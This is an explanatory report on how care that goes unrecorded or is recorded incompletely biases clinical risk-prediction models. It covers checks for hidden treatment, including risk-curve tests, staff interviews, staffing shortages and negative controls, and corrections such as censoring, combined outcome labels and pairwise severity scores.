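Developers could also remove every input that doctors use to choose treatment. For pre-eclampsia, those inputs include blood pressure, so the model would lose some of its most useful information. The remaining inputs might still be correlated with the deleted ones, as wheezing is with asthma.

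The shortage of untreated high-risk patients described earlier is a problem both for excluding treated women and for weighting the data by each woman's chance of treatment. The experts also worried that, with some versions of weighting, doctors would have to know that chance before using the model.

The panel also considered standardised care, in which every woman with a given sign gets the same treatment at the same dose. The model's predictions would then at least refer to a clearly defined kind of care, but the data couldn't show what would happen to these women without treatment. In practice, doctors differ over when to start blood pressure drugs, even under national guidelines.

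The errors about fever and high blood pressure are relatively easy to catch because obstetricians know that both are dangerous. *Other design considerations*, from the same project as the notes, points out that people can't be as confident a result is wrong when they don't know the true direction of the effect. An effect with the right direction but the wrong size is even harder to notice. If treatment had halved the apparent danger of high blood pressure instead of hiding it, the model would have looked reasonable.

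### Readmission after leaving hospital

Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained it on 195,901 patients, using 3,956 inputs for each, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and previous hospital visits. About 9% of the patients were readmitted.

A few recent outpatient visits raised a patient's predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in the past year lowered it. Caruana and colleagues explain that these patients were getting regular care. Many were on dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure, and came to the hospital once or twice a week.

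In this case the hospital recorded the care, and the developers used that record as an input to the model. The low score depends on the visits continuing, because people with kidney failure need dialysis to stay alive. The paper doesn't estimate the risk without the visits, and the researchers didn't edit this part of the model.

Care after discharge is a separate problem because, as with CHARP, it comes too late to be an input, even if a nurse records her phone calls. In the United States, hospitals with unusually high readmission rates pay a penalty, which gives them a reason to call the patients they are most worried about. Caruana and colleagues didn't study whether such calls lowered these patients' scores.

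Decisions about when to discharge patients also affect the data. The model gave babies under about two months old a lower risk of readmission. Caruana and colleagues think this is partly because hospitals don't send newborns home when they seem to be in danger. A low score for a baby who has gone home is therefore not a reason to discharge newborns earlier.

### Choosing patients for extra support

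Care-management programmes give extra help to people who might otherwise end up in hospital. Staff often choose whom to help using both risk scores and their own judgement. *Bridging the impactibility gap in population health management* (Orlowski, Snow and colleagues, 2021) reviews 20 studies of methods for finding patients who would benefit from such programmes.

In one study, nurses and doctors referred older hospital patients to a programme for preventing readmissions. Their decisions agreed with scores based on electronic records 65% of the time. Staff also considered whether a patient's illnesses were under control and whether she needed help from social services or special equipment at home.

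If the developers of a later model have a list of who joined the programme but not these reasons, they have the problem of hidden knowledge described earlier. The review doesn't measure the resulting bias or describe a correction for it.

The bias may sometimes make patients look riskier. Orlowski and colleagues found that programmes aimed at people with particular illnesses didn't consistently reduce hospital admissions, and some were followed by more emergency admissions. If a programme causes extra admissions, perhaps because nurses discover problems that need hospital treatment, δ is negative and the observed risk is higher than the untreated risk. A naive model would then overestimate these patients' risk of admission without the programme.

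### Falls and missed appointments

Some preventive work on hospital wards goes unrecorded, as the Mumbai visits did. The Belgian nurses' unlogged work to keep patients' surroundings safe could hide a risk of falls if they did more of it for unsteady patients. If nurses turned frail patients more often than the records show, that could also hide a risk of pressure injuries, which are wounds caused by lying in one position too long. The Belgian study didn't test a risk model, so it can't show how large either error would be.

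How reminders bias a model of missed appointments depends on who gets them. Suppose a clinic texts every patient and the text cuts everyone's chance of missing the appointment by a quarter. A model trained on the results will underestimate the risk without a text, but it will still rank patients correctly. If a receptionist instead phones only patients who have missed appointments before, and doesn't log the calls, those patients may look more reliable than they are.

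## Finding signs of missing care in a dataset

The receptionist's unlogged calls could still leave signs. The patients she phoned might turn up more often than expected from their history, and miss more appointments while she was on holiday. She would probably remember some of the calls, and the phone system might have stored the numbers. Developers can look for each of these signs before anyone uses a risk score. A positive result is usually more informative than a negative one, because every check misses some kinds of care.

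### Risk curves that contradict medicine

The asthma finding stood out because doctors know that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) describe a way to search for such contradictions automatically. (A first version appeared in 2022 as *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*.) They use a generalised additive model, the same kind Caruana's team used for pneumonia, with a separate curve for each input. Decision trees produce the curves by splitting patients at cut-off values, so a curve can have a sudden step where other methods would smooth it into a slope.

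The researchers run two tests on each curve. One looks for jumps. At each step, they replace the step with a straight line between the neighbouring points and calculate how well each version fits the recorded deaths:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the step) − log P(outcomes | curve with the line)

A large positive T means a sudden change fits the outcomes better than a gradual one. Steps can arise by chance where there are few patients, so the researchers refit the model on 100 random resamples of the data to see which steps persist.

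The other test looks for "paradoxical" falls, where risk goes down as patients get sicker, by finding points where the risk curve stops rising and starts to fall. The researchers ignore curves that fall and then rise, because a U shape is less suspicious than a peak and usually reflects a healthy range with higher risk on either side.

The main example is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In APACHE II, a standard severity score for intensive care, more creatinine always means more risk. In real records from one American hospital, patients with moderately high levels (3 to 5 mg/dL) had the highest risk of death, and the risk fell sharply above that. The researchers then looked up the treatments and found that the use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. They conclude that dialysis and closer monitoring had made the sickest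 patients safer than the moderately ill ones.

The increase in dialysis at 6 fits this explanation better than the increase at 3, since risk is highest just above 3. The two groups may also have different illnesses. Someone with very high creatinine may have had kidney failure for years, while a moderate level can indicate sudden kidney damage in a critically ill patient. Lengerich and colleagues accept that establishing the cause would require prospective studies.

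The method was applied to the 1980s pneumonia data and to three versions of MIMIC, an intensive care database from an American hospital. The versions cover 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays over three decades.

| Input | Data | Pattern in the risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creatinine | Newest MIMIC | Peaks at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls |
| Sodium | All three MIMIC versions | Falls from 150 mEq/L, and is lower above 155 than at 145 |
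| Blood urea nitrogen (another kidney measure) | Pneumonia | Rises fast from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays flat to 80 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps up below 80 mmHg |
| Age | All three MIMIC versions | Jumps up at 80 |

The sodium result is the clearest sign of helpful treatment. Too much sodium in the blood is dangerous, and the treatment records show that patients got more water and electrolytes at about the level where the risk began to fall. The blood pressure result is harder to interpret. If staff gave an effective treatment to everyone with a blood pressure below 80, risk should drop there, but it rises. The jump in risk at age 80 would fit care that doctors give less often to older patients.

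Some patterns faded as practice changed. The jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out in the newer data, as had much of the steep rise for blood urea nitrogen, but the creatinine paradox had grown stronger.

Lengerich and colleagues could check their suspicions because the newest MIMIC data include treatments. A developer whose data lack the treatment sees only an unusual curve and has to ask staff what happens at that point. Some unusual curves are false alarms. Catalog of Bias' *End-digit preference bias* explains that staff tend to round measurements to numbers ending in zero or five, or to record a value just to one side of a treatment threshold. Either habit could put unusual patients at a round number and produce a jump unrelated to treatment.

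### Why gradual care leaves no jump

The formula for observed risk explains what these tests can miss. For an input x, such as the number of missed doses,

μ(x) = p0(x) − π(x)δ(x)

If untreated risk p0 and the benefit of help δ both change gradually with x, the curve can jump only where π jumps, which happens when staff follow a strict rule. The curve can fall only where πδ grows faster than p0.

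Suppose a visit cuts any patient's risk of a hospital stay by 75%. Under a strict rule, workers visit half of the patients who have missed five or more doses and nobody else. Under a gradual policy, the share they visit rises by five percentage points with each missed dose, reaching half at ten doses.

| Missed doses | Untreated risk | Observed risk, strict rule | Observed risk, gradual policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
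| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| 4 | 26% | 26% | 22% |
| 6 | 34% | 21% | 26% |
| 8 | 42% | 26% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 31% | 31% |

A naive model would underestimate the risk at ten missed doses by 19 points under either policy. Under the strict rule, the risk curve visibly falls between four and six missed doses, but under the gradual policy it rises smoothly, so no doctor would question it.

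Similarly, when Lengerich and colleagues simulated strict and loose adherence to a threshold, a hump replaced the jump when staff followed the threshold only loosely. They expect risk curves to become smoother as care becomes more personal, which is good for patients but would make missing care harder to spot this way. Help that goes to everyone equally, such as an automatic text message, lowers the whole curve without leaving a jump or a hump.

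In Mumbai, the dashboard moved patients to HIGH at four missed doses, so the jump test would be worth trying there. The test would detect visits only if workers followed the dashboard fairly closely, and the evidence on whether they did is mixed.

### Asking staff about pairs of patients

Staff usually know why they helped one patient and not another, but may find it hard to list their reasons without specific cases to consider. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing staff two patients at a time, one who got a treatment and one who didn't, and asking why only one was treated.

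In three intensive care databases, mechanical ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it, even after adjustment for age, sex, severity and vital signs. That estimate is almost certainly wrong. Doctors put patients on ventilators for good reasons, and some of those reasons are probably missing from the databases.

In a useful pair, the recorded data can't explain why the doctor treated one patient and not the other. If both patients have a recorded severity score of 5, the doctor can't cite severity as the reason for ventilating only one of them and has to name something else, such as how hard that patient was struggling to breathe. A pair in which the ventilated patient scored 5 and the other scored 10 can be even better, because the recorded severity would favor ventilating the other patient. Exact matches are rare when there are many inputs, so the researchers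 also pair patients who had the same estimated chance of treatment.

Plečko and colleagues prove that the treated patient in such pairs will tend to have more of the hidden factors if each factor makes treatment more likely and the factors tend to occur together. For pairs in which the treated patient looks less ill, the hidden factors also mustn't be too closely related to the recorded ones. In a simulation where this relationship was strong, simple matching worked better.

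The researchers used clinical notes in their experiments instead of questioning doctors. For 2,000 pairs from one of the databases, a language model estimated the ventilated patient's chance of ventilation from the measurements and the notes. The researchers then deleted each condition that appeared only in that patient's notes and kept it as a candidate if the estimate fell by more than one percentage point. They considered 17 of the 20 most common candidates clinically plausible, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

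Adding those 17 to the analysis did not remove the apparent harm from ventilation. The researchers suspect this is because even highly relevant conditions appear in only a minority of patients' notes. Doctors answering in person might do better, but this has not been tested.

The method is for finding missing patient characteristics, and it requires a record of who got the treatment. If the visits weren't recorded, developers can't pair treated patients with untreated ones. They could instead pair patients who have the same recorded facts but different outcomes, and ask workers what they did for each patient.

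The earlier two-group example shows how often this would work. In group A, workers visited 800 of the 1,000 patients: 720 of the 840 who stayed out of hospital (86%) and 80 of the 160 who were admitted (50%). If a developer picks one patient with each outcome at random, the chance that workers visited only the one who stayed out of hospital is 0.86 × 0.50, or 43%. The chance that they visited only the one who was admitted is 7%. About two dozen pairs would therefore probably reveal the visits. In group B, where visits were rare, only about 6% of pairs would be informative.

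The proofs don't cover this version, because they concern pairs that differ in treatment. Workers may also remember their help differently once they know how a patient fared, so the interviewer should ask soon and not reveal the outcomes. The interviewer could also show workers two current patients and ask whom they would visit first. The answers would describe the treatment policy but couldn't show whether visits help.

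### Times and places with less help

If unrecorded help keeps a group of patients safe, they should do worse when a staff shortage leaves less time for them. Suppose help lowers a patient's risk by δ on average, and the share of patients who get it falls from π to π′. If nothing else changes, the observed risk rises by (π − π′)δ. A developer can look for this rise using only the dates of the shortage and the outcomes before and during it, without records of individual visits.

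Studies have linked nursing shortages to worse patient outcomes. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) measured understaffing relative to each ward's typical staffing, using 77,289 admissions on 82 Japanese wards. Patients who experienced daytime understaffing died in hospital and were readmitted more often. Evening and night understaffing was not associated with either outcome, but was associated with longer stays. In *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, which covers 626,313 admissions at four hospital trusts, each day of below-average registered nurse staffing in the first five days of a stay was associated with an 8% higher rate of death.

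Comparing the same ward at different times is safer than comparing different wards. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, found a 59% lower risk of death where nursing hours covered more than 90% of patients' needs. Staffing probably doesn't explain all of that gap, because sicker patients are more likely to die anyway and also need more nursing hours, so the same number of nurses covers a smaller share of their needs.

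Staff shortages give the most convincing evidence about missing care when their causes are unrelated to the patients. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) studies a Danish parental leave programme that reduced nurse employment by 15% in hospitals and 10% in nursing homes. More heart attack patients returned to hospital within 30 days, and deaths rose in nursing homes but not in hospitals. The working-paper version estimates the increase in nursing home deaths at 13% for people aged 85 and over.

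Holidays are a less reliable comparison. Chiou, Chen and colleagues, in *Holiday ratio of hospitalization and 30‐day readmission rates among cancer patients*, found that colon cancer patients whose hospital stays included a larger share of holidays had a different likelihood of readmission, and called for better cover during holidays. But hospitals often postpone planned operations over a holiday, so the patients on the ward may differ from the usual ones.

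These studies measure the effect of all nursing care, including recorded care, and they mostly report averages. To find missing care, a developer would compare how much risk changes in each group during a staff shortage. A group with low risk scores whose outcomes get much worse has probably been depending on help from staff. But the check can miss the most dependent patients, because staff who are short of time may prioritize them over other patients.

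Sites without an outreach programme offer another comparison if their patients and record-keeping are similar. Some formal statistical tests also use differences between sites, but they are designed to detect hidden patient characteristics. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) presents one that can pool patients from different hospitals. It requires a record of which patients got the treatment, so it can't help when nobody logged the visits. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) adds that, in practice, sites rarely differ enough for such tests while still meeting their assumptions.

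### Outcomes that the help could not affect

When outcomes get worse during a shortage, the patients may have been sicker that month. Researchers can check for this with a negative-control outcome, which is one that the missing care couldn't have changed. If home visits only help people take their medicine, a shortage of visits shouldn't affect how many patients break an arm. If broken arms increase along with other hospital stays, something else has probably changed as well.

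Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set out two conditions for a good control outcome. The exposure (here, the shortage) must not cause it, and it must be open to the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest. Broken arms meet the first condition but may fail the second. A flu outbreak, for instance, could send more patients to hospital without causing fractures. Admissions for an unrelated infection would be a better control for this bias.

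Checking for differences in recording requires a separate control outcome. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains that the same factors must determine whether staff notice and record this control and the outcome being studied. If an understaffed clinic misses mild illnesses, fractures are a poor control because nearly all of them are treated and recorded.

A control outcome that doesn't change is only weak reassurance. Bots and colleagues point out that the outcome may be too rare, that two biases may cancel each other out, or that the control may share only some of the biases. They cite a review of 184 papers using negative controls, only 4.3% of which gave a reason for expecting the control to share the bias.

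Negative controls can also be poor at detecting errors that make a real effect look smaller, such as the misclassification caused by an incomplete visit log. Bots and colleagues suggest that positive controls may work better for these errors. A developer could check whether the records reproduce the benefit of a service that trials have shown to work. If the benefit looks far too small, the log may be missing many people who received the service.

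### Phone records, access logs and expense claims

Other systems may hold traces of care that never reached the patient's record. A phone log gives the number, time and length of each call, and a developer can match the numbers to those of patients. It doesn't show what the worker said or who answered, which matters where families share a phone, and it misses calls from workers' own phones. A travel claim may show that a worker went to a particular district on a particular day, but not whose home she visited. That is enough to tell whether visits dropped in a given month, but not to fill in a treatment column.

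Electronic records also keep access logs, which list who opened which patient's file and when. *A Scalable and Extensible Logical Data Model of Electronic Health Record* reports that these logs can also show whether a nurse was reading or entering data, and which part of the record she had open. A nurse who opened a patient's file for ten minutes and entered nothing could equally have been on the phone to that patient or preparing for a meeting.

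Tawfik, Rule and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Domains for Measuring Health Care Delivery With Electronic Health Record Metadata*, are hopeful about using such logs to study teamwork and continuity of care, including messages and documented phone calls. They caution that software still can't reliably work out which task a series of clicks belongs to, that methods may not transfer between hospitals, and that the logs miss much of what staff do in person. Most home visits and bedside help are therefore missing from the logs.

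Staff could tally their calls and visits for a week, as the Finnish student doctors did. The developer could then check how many of them appear in the logs to estimate how much of this care the logs capture.

### Language models reading notes

A language model may be able to extract care that staff describe in free text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Identification of Nursing Diagnoses and Interventions From Nursing Records*, tested this on notes from a Chinese intensive care unit. Their system assigns each note standard codes from a list that includes 201 nursing interventions. It splits the note into pieces, finds the closest code definitions and the closest examples among 1,500 notes that people had already coded, and gives all of this to the model.

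On 100 test notes coded by three senior nurses, about 85% of the interventions the best model listed were correct (its precision), and it found about 85% of those the nurses had found (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.84. Without the definitions and examples, the same model scored 0.02, presumably because it didn't know the codes. The nurses often disagreed before they settled on the answers, and the test notes contained only about half of the possible interventions.

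*Using Open-Source Large Language Models to Identify Access to Germline Genetic Testing* reports an even higher F1 of 0.91 for determining from notes whether American veterans with breast cancer had access to genetic testing. In the test set, the answer was yes for 72% of patients, so a program that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.72, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84. A smaller model in the same study scored 0.81, lower than that program would.

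Newer models can probably read notes more accurately, but they can't find care that nobody wrote down. Nurses in the Italian surgical study recorded so little of their work that a model finding 85% of the entries would recover about 40% of the technical care and under 3% of the teaching.

A note that doesn't mention a visit is not evidence that there wasn't one, so it is important that a model checking notes for missing care can give an answer other than "yes" or "no". *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* describes a system for German nursing homes in which the model can also answer "no indication".

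Even good recall can leave a large error in the estimate of untreated risk. In the first example, workers visited 90 of 100 patients, and the untreated risk was 50%. If a model finds 85% of those visits with no false positives, about 13.5 visited patients remain grouped with the 10 who had no visit. This group has about 6.4 hospital stays, so the untreated risk appears to be 27% instead of 50%. A risk model that uses visits recovered from notes as a treatment indicator therefore has to allow for errors in them.

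### Checking one suspicious group

Suppose a developer has data on the two groups from the earlier example but no record of visits. Patients in group A missed several doses last week and have an observed risk of 16%. Patients in group B missed one dose and have an observed risk of 19%. Missing more doses shouldn't make anyone safer, so she looks into group A.

The workers say they choose whom to visit by judgement, so she expects no jump in the risk curve and finds none. She then shows them 20 pairs of patients from group A, without saying who went into hospital. In nine pairs they remember visiting only the patient who stayed well, and in one pair they remember visiting only the patient who was hospitalised.

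Next she looks at a month when many workers were on leave. Travel claims suggest visits fell by half. She counts hospital treatment for injuries as a control outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital stays, normal staffing | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 193 of 1,000 (19%) |
| Hospital stays, half the visits | 70 of 250 (28%) | 49 of 250 (20%) |
| Injuries, normal staffing | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
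| Injuries, half the visits | 5 of 250 (2%) | 5 of 250 (2%) |

The 250 patients in group A had 70 hospital stays. At the normal rate they would have had about 40, and chance alone would rarely push that above 52. Group B hardly changed. The injury data show no sign of a general problem, but five cases are too few to rule one out. The underlying injury rate could have more than doubled without her being able to tell.

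She can also roughly estimate the untreated risk. If losing half the visits added 12 percentage points in group A, losing the other half should add another 12, bringing the risk to 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% for group B. This assumes that workers cut visits evenly. If they kept visiting the patients who benefited most, 40% is too low. If they also made fewer phone calls that month, part of the increase comes from the drop in calls.

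The 40% figure is too uncertain to put into a model. But she has enough evidence to tell the manager not to use the scores to take visits away from group A, and to ask the workers to start logging their visits.

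## Changing the training examples or the outcome label

The developer in that example has good reason to distrust the low scores in group A, but only a rough idea of how much the visits help. Some corrections don't require her to estimate that effect, because they change which patients the model learns from or what it learns to predict. Most of them still need a record of who got help. The main exception replaces recorded outcomes with judgements about which of two patients is sicker.

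Much of this work comes from research on sepsis. Paxton, Niculescu-Mizil and Saria (2013), in *Developing Predictive Models Using Electronic Medical Records*, warned that hospital records contain biases that off-the-shelf machine-learning methods don't account for. Their example was the early prediction of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. If a patient with severe sepsis gets a large dose of fluid through a drip and never goes into shock, an ordinary training table labels her 0, the same as a patient who was never in danger. Later papers call this confounding by medical interventions.

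### Training only on untreated patients

The simplest correction is to drop everyone who got the treatment. As the example of patients who live alone showed, this fails if the remaining patients were at lower risk to begin with.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with an infection and identical records at noon, 300 get worse by evening. Without fluids, 60% of those 300 and 10% of the 700 who stay stable would go into shock, so the group's untreated risk at noon is 25%. Doctors give fluids to 250 of the 300, which cuts the risk for those 250 from 60% to 20%.

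| | Patients | Went into shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got worse, had fluids | 250 | 50 |
| Got worse, no fluids | 50 | 30 |
| Stayed stable, no fluids | 700 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 |

A naive model that predicts at noon would estimate the risk of shock at 15%. A model trained only on the 750 untreated patients would estimate it at 13%, because 100 of them went into shock. Dropping the treated patients makes the estimate worse because it removes most of the people who were getting sicker.

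If doctors had chosen the 250 patients at random, the remaining patients would have been representative of the whole group, and the estimate would have been 25%. The correction also works for a model that makes its prediction in the evening from the evening readings. Among patients who had got worse, 30 of the 50 who did not receive fluids went into shock, which gives the correct risk of 60%.

Van Geloven and colleagues warn against reading such a model's output as the risk if treatment stopped. In their preprint's version of the blood pressure example, a model built only on people who weren't taking pills would predict a five-year risk of about 8%, compared with 11% for someone taking them. The lower figure doesn't mean that stopping the pills would lower a person's risk.

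Some developers have instead trained only on treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues mention a model whose developers suggested using it to decide whether to operate, although every patient in the data had undergone the operation. Like the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, these records contain no information about the alternative.

None of this is possible if nobody logged the treatment, because the developer doesn't know whom to drop. With an incomplete log, dropping the logged patients gives the same misleading answer as in the earlier example, an untreated risk of 17% instead of 50%. (In Mumbai, Killian and colleagues got around the missing log by guessing which weeks could have included a visit.)

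### Ending follow-up when treatment starts

Dropping a treated patient also discards the hours before her treatment, when she was still untreated. A method called censoring keeps those hours and treats everything afterwards as unknown.

Henry, Hager and colleagues (2015), in *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock*, applied it to 16,234 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They censored patients with severe sepsis who got at least 500 ml of fluid at once, a typical treatment for preventing shock. These patients fell into two groups:

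- 209 had the fluid and never went into shock. Nobody knows whether they would have done so without it, so the model uses their data only up to the treatment.
- Others had the fluid and went into shock anyway. The treatment may have delayed the shock, so without it the shock could have begun at any time between the treatment and the recorded onset. The researchers made 100 copies of the training data, drew a plausible onset time for each of these patients in each copy, and averaged the resulting models.

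The underlying method, a Cox model, estimates how quickly patients with given readings go into shock. It assumes that patients who leave follow-up would have fared like patients with the same readings who stayed. For the 1,000 patients above, a model with only the noon readings would rely on the 250 treated patients resembling the other 750, and would again give 13%. TREWScore updates its inputs as new measurements come in, so it compares deteriorating patients with each other. That makes the assumption more believable, though doctors may still respond to things that aren't in the data.

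On patients set aside for testing, TREWScore had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for a general warning score already used in hospitals. At a threshold that caught 85% of the patients who went into shock, TREWScore flagged them a median of 28 hours beforehand, with false alarms for a third of the other patients. The researchers excluded the 42 treated test patients who never went into shock from these figures because their untreated outcomes were unknown. They compared TREWScore with existing screening tools, not with a version that ignored treatment, so the results don't show how much the censoring helped. Only 1.3% of all the patients were given fluid and avoided shock, so the gain may have been small.

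The developer also has to decide which treatment ends follow-up. A tutorial by Saria and Soleimani, *Machine Learning and Counterfactual Reasoning for "Personalized" Decision-Making in Healthcare*, shows a typical patient getting an antibiotic, then 500 ml of fluid, then 1,200 ml, then drugs to raise her blood pressure. TREWScore's follow-up ends when the patient gets the 500 ml of fluid, so its scores estimate the risk without that fluid but with any antibiotics the patient had already received.

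Censoring requires more information than dropping patients does, because the developer must know when each treatment began. Censoring can't correct for a home visit that nobody logged.

### Counting rescue care as a bad outcome

Developers can instead keep every patient and change the label to count emergency treatment as a bad outcome if the patient needed it to survive. The patient is then labeled 1 whether or not the treatment saved her.

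Cooper and colleagues used a label of this kind in their 2005 pneumonia study. A patient had a "dire outcome" if she died within 30 days, had a severe complication, or went to intensive care at the start because of respiratory failure, shock, or cardiac or respiratory arrest. The team trained 11 models on 1,601 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, and tested them on the other 686 patients in the data. They had chosen the broader label for other reasons, so the study didn't test whether the label corrects for treatment.

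A simple formula gives the error in such a label. Everyone who would have had the bad outcome without rescue care still counts as 1, either because it happened or because staff stepped in. The only extra 1s come from patients who got rescue care and would have been fine without it. If u is their share of all patients, then

risk on the combined label = p0 + u

The label is therefore accurate when staff intervene only when patients need it. Otherwise, the model learns how readily staff intervene. The table shows the 1,000 patients with an infection at three hypothetical hospitals, with fluids counted as a bad outcome. The untreated risk is 25% at all three.

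| Who gets fluids | Had fluids | Shock without fluids | Risk on the combined label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 of those who got worse | 100 | 190 | 29% |
| 250 of those who got worse | 250 | 100 | 35% |
| 250 of those who got worse and 200 stable patients | 450 | 80 | 53% |

A developer who pooled data from these hospitals could easily conclude that the third had the sickest patients. This is a realistic worry with the pneumonia data, since the original investigators chose Pittsburgh and Boston partly because doctors in the two areas seemed to manage patients differently.

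Cooper and colleagues limited the problem by counting an intensive care admission as a bad outcome only if the patient was already critically ill. But a patient with asthma who was admitted to intensive care as a precaution, and did well there, would still get a label of 0. Counting every admission would change her label to 1, but it would also give a 1 to patients who never needed intensive care.

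A label can also depend on treatment without anyone intending it. In the TREWScore study, the definition of septic shock required the patient to have received a certain amount of fluid, such as 1,200 ml in total. A patient with equally low blood pressure who had received too little fluid didn't count as being in shock.

The combined label can restore a ranking that treatment has reversed. In the earlier two-group example, counting each visit as a bad outcome gives a risk of 88% for group A and 24% for group B. This ranks the groups correctly but overstates group A's true untreated risk, which is 40%. The ranking is correct because workers mostly visited the patients in danger. If they had mostly visited people who lived near the clinic, the model would have associated living near the clinic with higher risk.

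The method works only if the intervention that prevented the bad outcome was recorded. Intensive care nearly always is, but the method can't count an unlogged visit that kept a patient out of hospital.

### Learning from pairs of patients

All of these labels depend on what happened after the prediction, and unrecorded care during that time biases them. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, avoid using later outcomes. They start from the observation that doctors find it hard to score how ill a patient is but can often easily say which of two patients is more ill.

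Each training example is a pair of patient states. A state is everything measured about a patient at one moment, such as heart rate, blood pressure and the latest blood results. The two states can come from different patients or from one patient at different times. A clinician marks the more severe state, or skips the pair if neither is clearly more severe. A written guideline that grades severity can also be used to produce the pairs automatically.

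The model has to find a score g that puts the pairs in the right order. In the simpler version, g is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights w, and training looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + λO × average of max(0, 1 − [g(sicker) − g(less sick)]) + λS × average of ([g(next) − g(now)] / time between)²

The middle term penalises any pair in which the sicker state does not score at least 1 higher than the other. If the sicker state scores 2.5 and the other 1.0, there is no penalty. If they score 1.2 and 1.0, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the penalty is 0.8. If they score 0.5 and 1.0, the order is wrong and the penalty is 1.5. The ½‖w‖² term keeps the weights small, because otherwise the model could widen every gap just by scaling up its weights.

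The last term penalises abrupt changes between one patient's consecutive measurements. A rise of 2 points in one hour adds a penalty of 4, while the same rise over four hours adds 0.25. Sepsis usually develops over hours, so a score that changes sharply from minute to minute probably reflects noise. The constants λO and λS set the weights of ordering and smoothness. For a heart condition that can change within minutes, a developer would choose a lower λS.

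A more flexible version replaces the weighted sum with a small set of decision trees, so the same measurement can be interpreted differently for different patients. For example, a creatinine level that is alarming in most people may be normal for someone with long-standing kidney disease.

### A simulated flu

Dyagilev and Saria used an invented disease to study what happens when treatment habits change. Each patient has a temperature and a white blood cell count, both on a ten-step scale. The temperature tends to climb in half of the patients, and the white cell count tends to climb in the other half. A patient who reaches step 10 on either scale dies. Between steps 6 and 9, she may get treatment, which returns her to a safe level.

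The researchers trained a logistic regression in the usual way, labelling each state by whether the patient died within the next ten time steps. They trained the two pairwise scores on pairs in which one patient was at least two steps worse on one measurement and no better on the other. They used 1,000 patients for training and 1,000 for testing, and varied the chance of treatment in each set. The last three columns give AUCs for predicting death.

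| Treatment in training data | Treatment in test data | Logistic regression | Pairwise, weighted sum | Pairwise, trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| Fever, 10% | Fever, 10% | 0.978 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Fever, 10% | None | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| Fever, 30% | None | 0.769 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
| Fever, 30% | High white cell count, 30% | 0.510 | 0.978 | 0.996 |

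In the last row, the training hospital treats fever and never treats a high white cell count. Few patients with fever die there, so the regression assigns fever a fairly low risk. The test hospital does the reverse, and the regression performs little better than guessing there. The pairwise scores hardly change, because a patient with a higher fever is sicker than one with a lower fever at either hospital. In the second row, where both hospitals treat fever equally often, the regression appears to perform very well.

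The simulation favors the pairwise method because the researchers built the pairs knowing that both measurements raised the risk of death, so the pairs were always right. The results show that correct comparisons can remain valid when treatment changes, but not how often real clinicians would make correct comparisons.

### The test on sepsis patients

Dyagilev and Saria then used records of 16,234 adults from the same Boston database as TREWScore, with 45 inputs. They compared pairs of patients using a sepsis guideline instead of clinicians' judgments. The guideline has four grades of increasing severity, which are no sign of illness, signs of inflammation, organ failure with infection, and septic shock. They drew 12,000 pairs for training and another 12,000 for testing, and the two patients in each pair had different grades.

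| | Pairs in the right order | AUC for shock within 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise, weighted sum | 86% | 0.84 |
| Pairwise, trees | 95% | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression trained to predict shock | not reported | 0.86 |
| APACHE II | 68% | 0.62 |
| SOFA (a score of organ failure) | 63% | 0.60 |

The results in the middle column are less impressive than they look because the pairwise scores were trained on the same guideline that determined the correct answers. The researchers say they expected these scores to perform best.

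It is harder to tell whether the scores capture changes that the four grades are too coarse to show. In 70% to 75% of the 587 patients with enough data, depending on the version, the average score was higher in the last six hours before shock than in the six hours before that. The score's trend also improved after at least 75% of the 81 occasions when a patient with low blood pressure had a dose of fluid. The smoothness penalty may help the scores capture such changes. In a further test on the invented flu, where the inputs included a coarse grade, the score jumped whenever the grade changed if the penalty was weak, but rose gradually with temperature if it was stronger.

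The pairwise scores also predicted shock fairly well, about as well as a regression trained for that task. The regression was trained without patients who received fluid and avoided shock, an exclusion that follows from Paxton and colleagues' argument. But the training and test patients came from the same hospital, with the same treatment habits, so only the simulation provides evidence that pairwise scores still work when treatment changes.

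### Why the pairs tolerate unlogged care

A clinician who compares two patients judges their current condition, so a visit next week can't affect her answer, whether or not anyone records it. In the two-group example, a health worker would probably say that a patient who has missed several doses is in more danger than one who has missed one. A model trained on such answers would rank group A above group B without any record of visits, which none of the other methods in this section can do.

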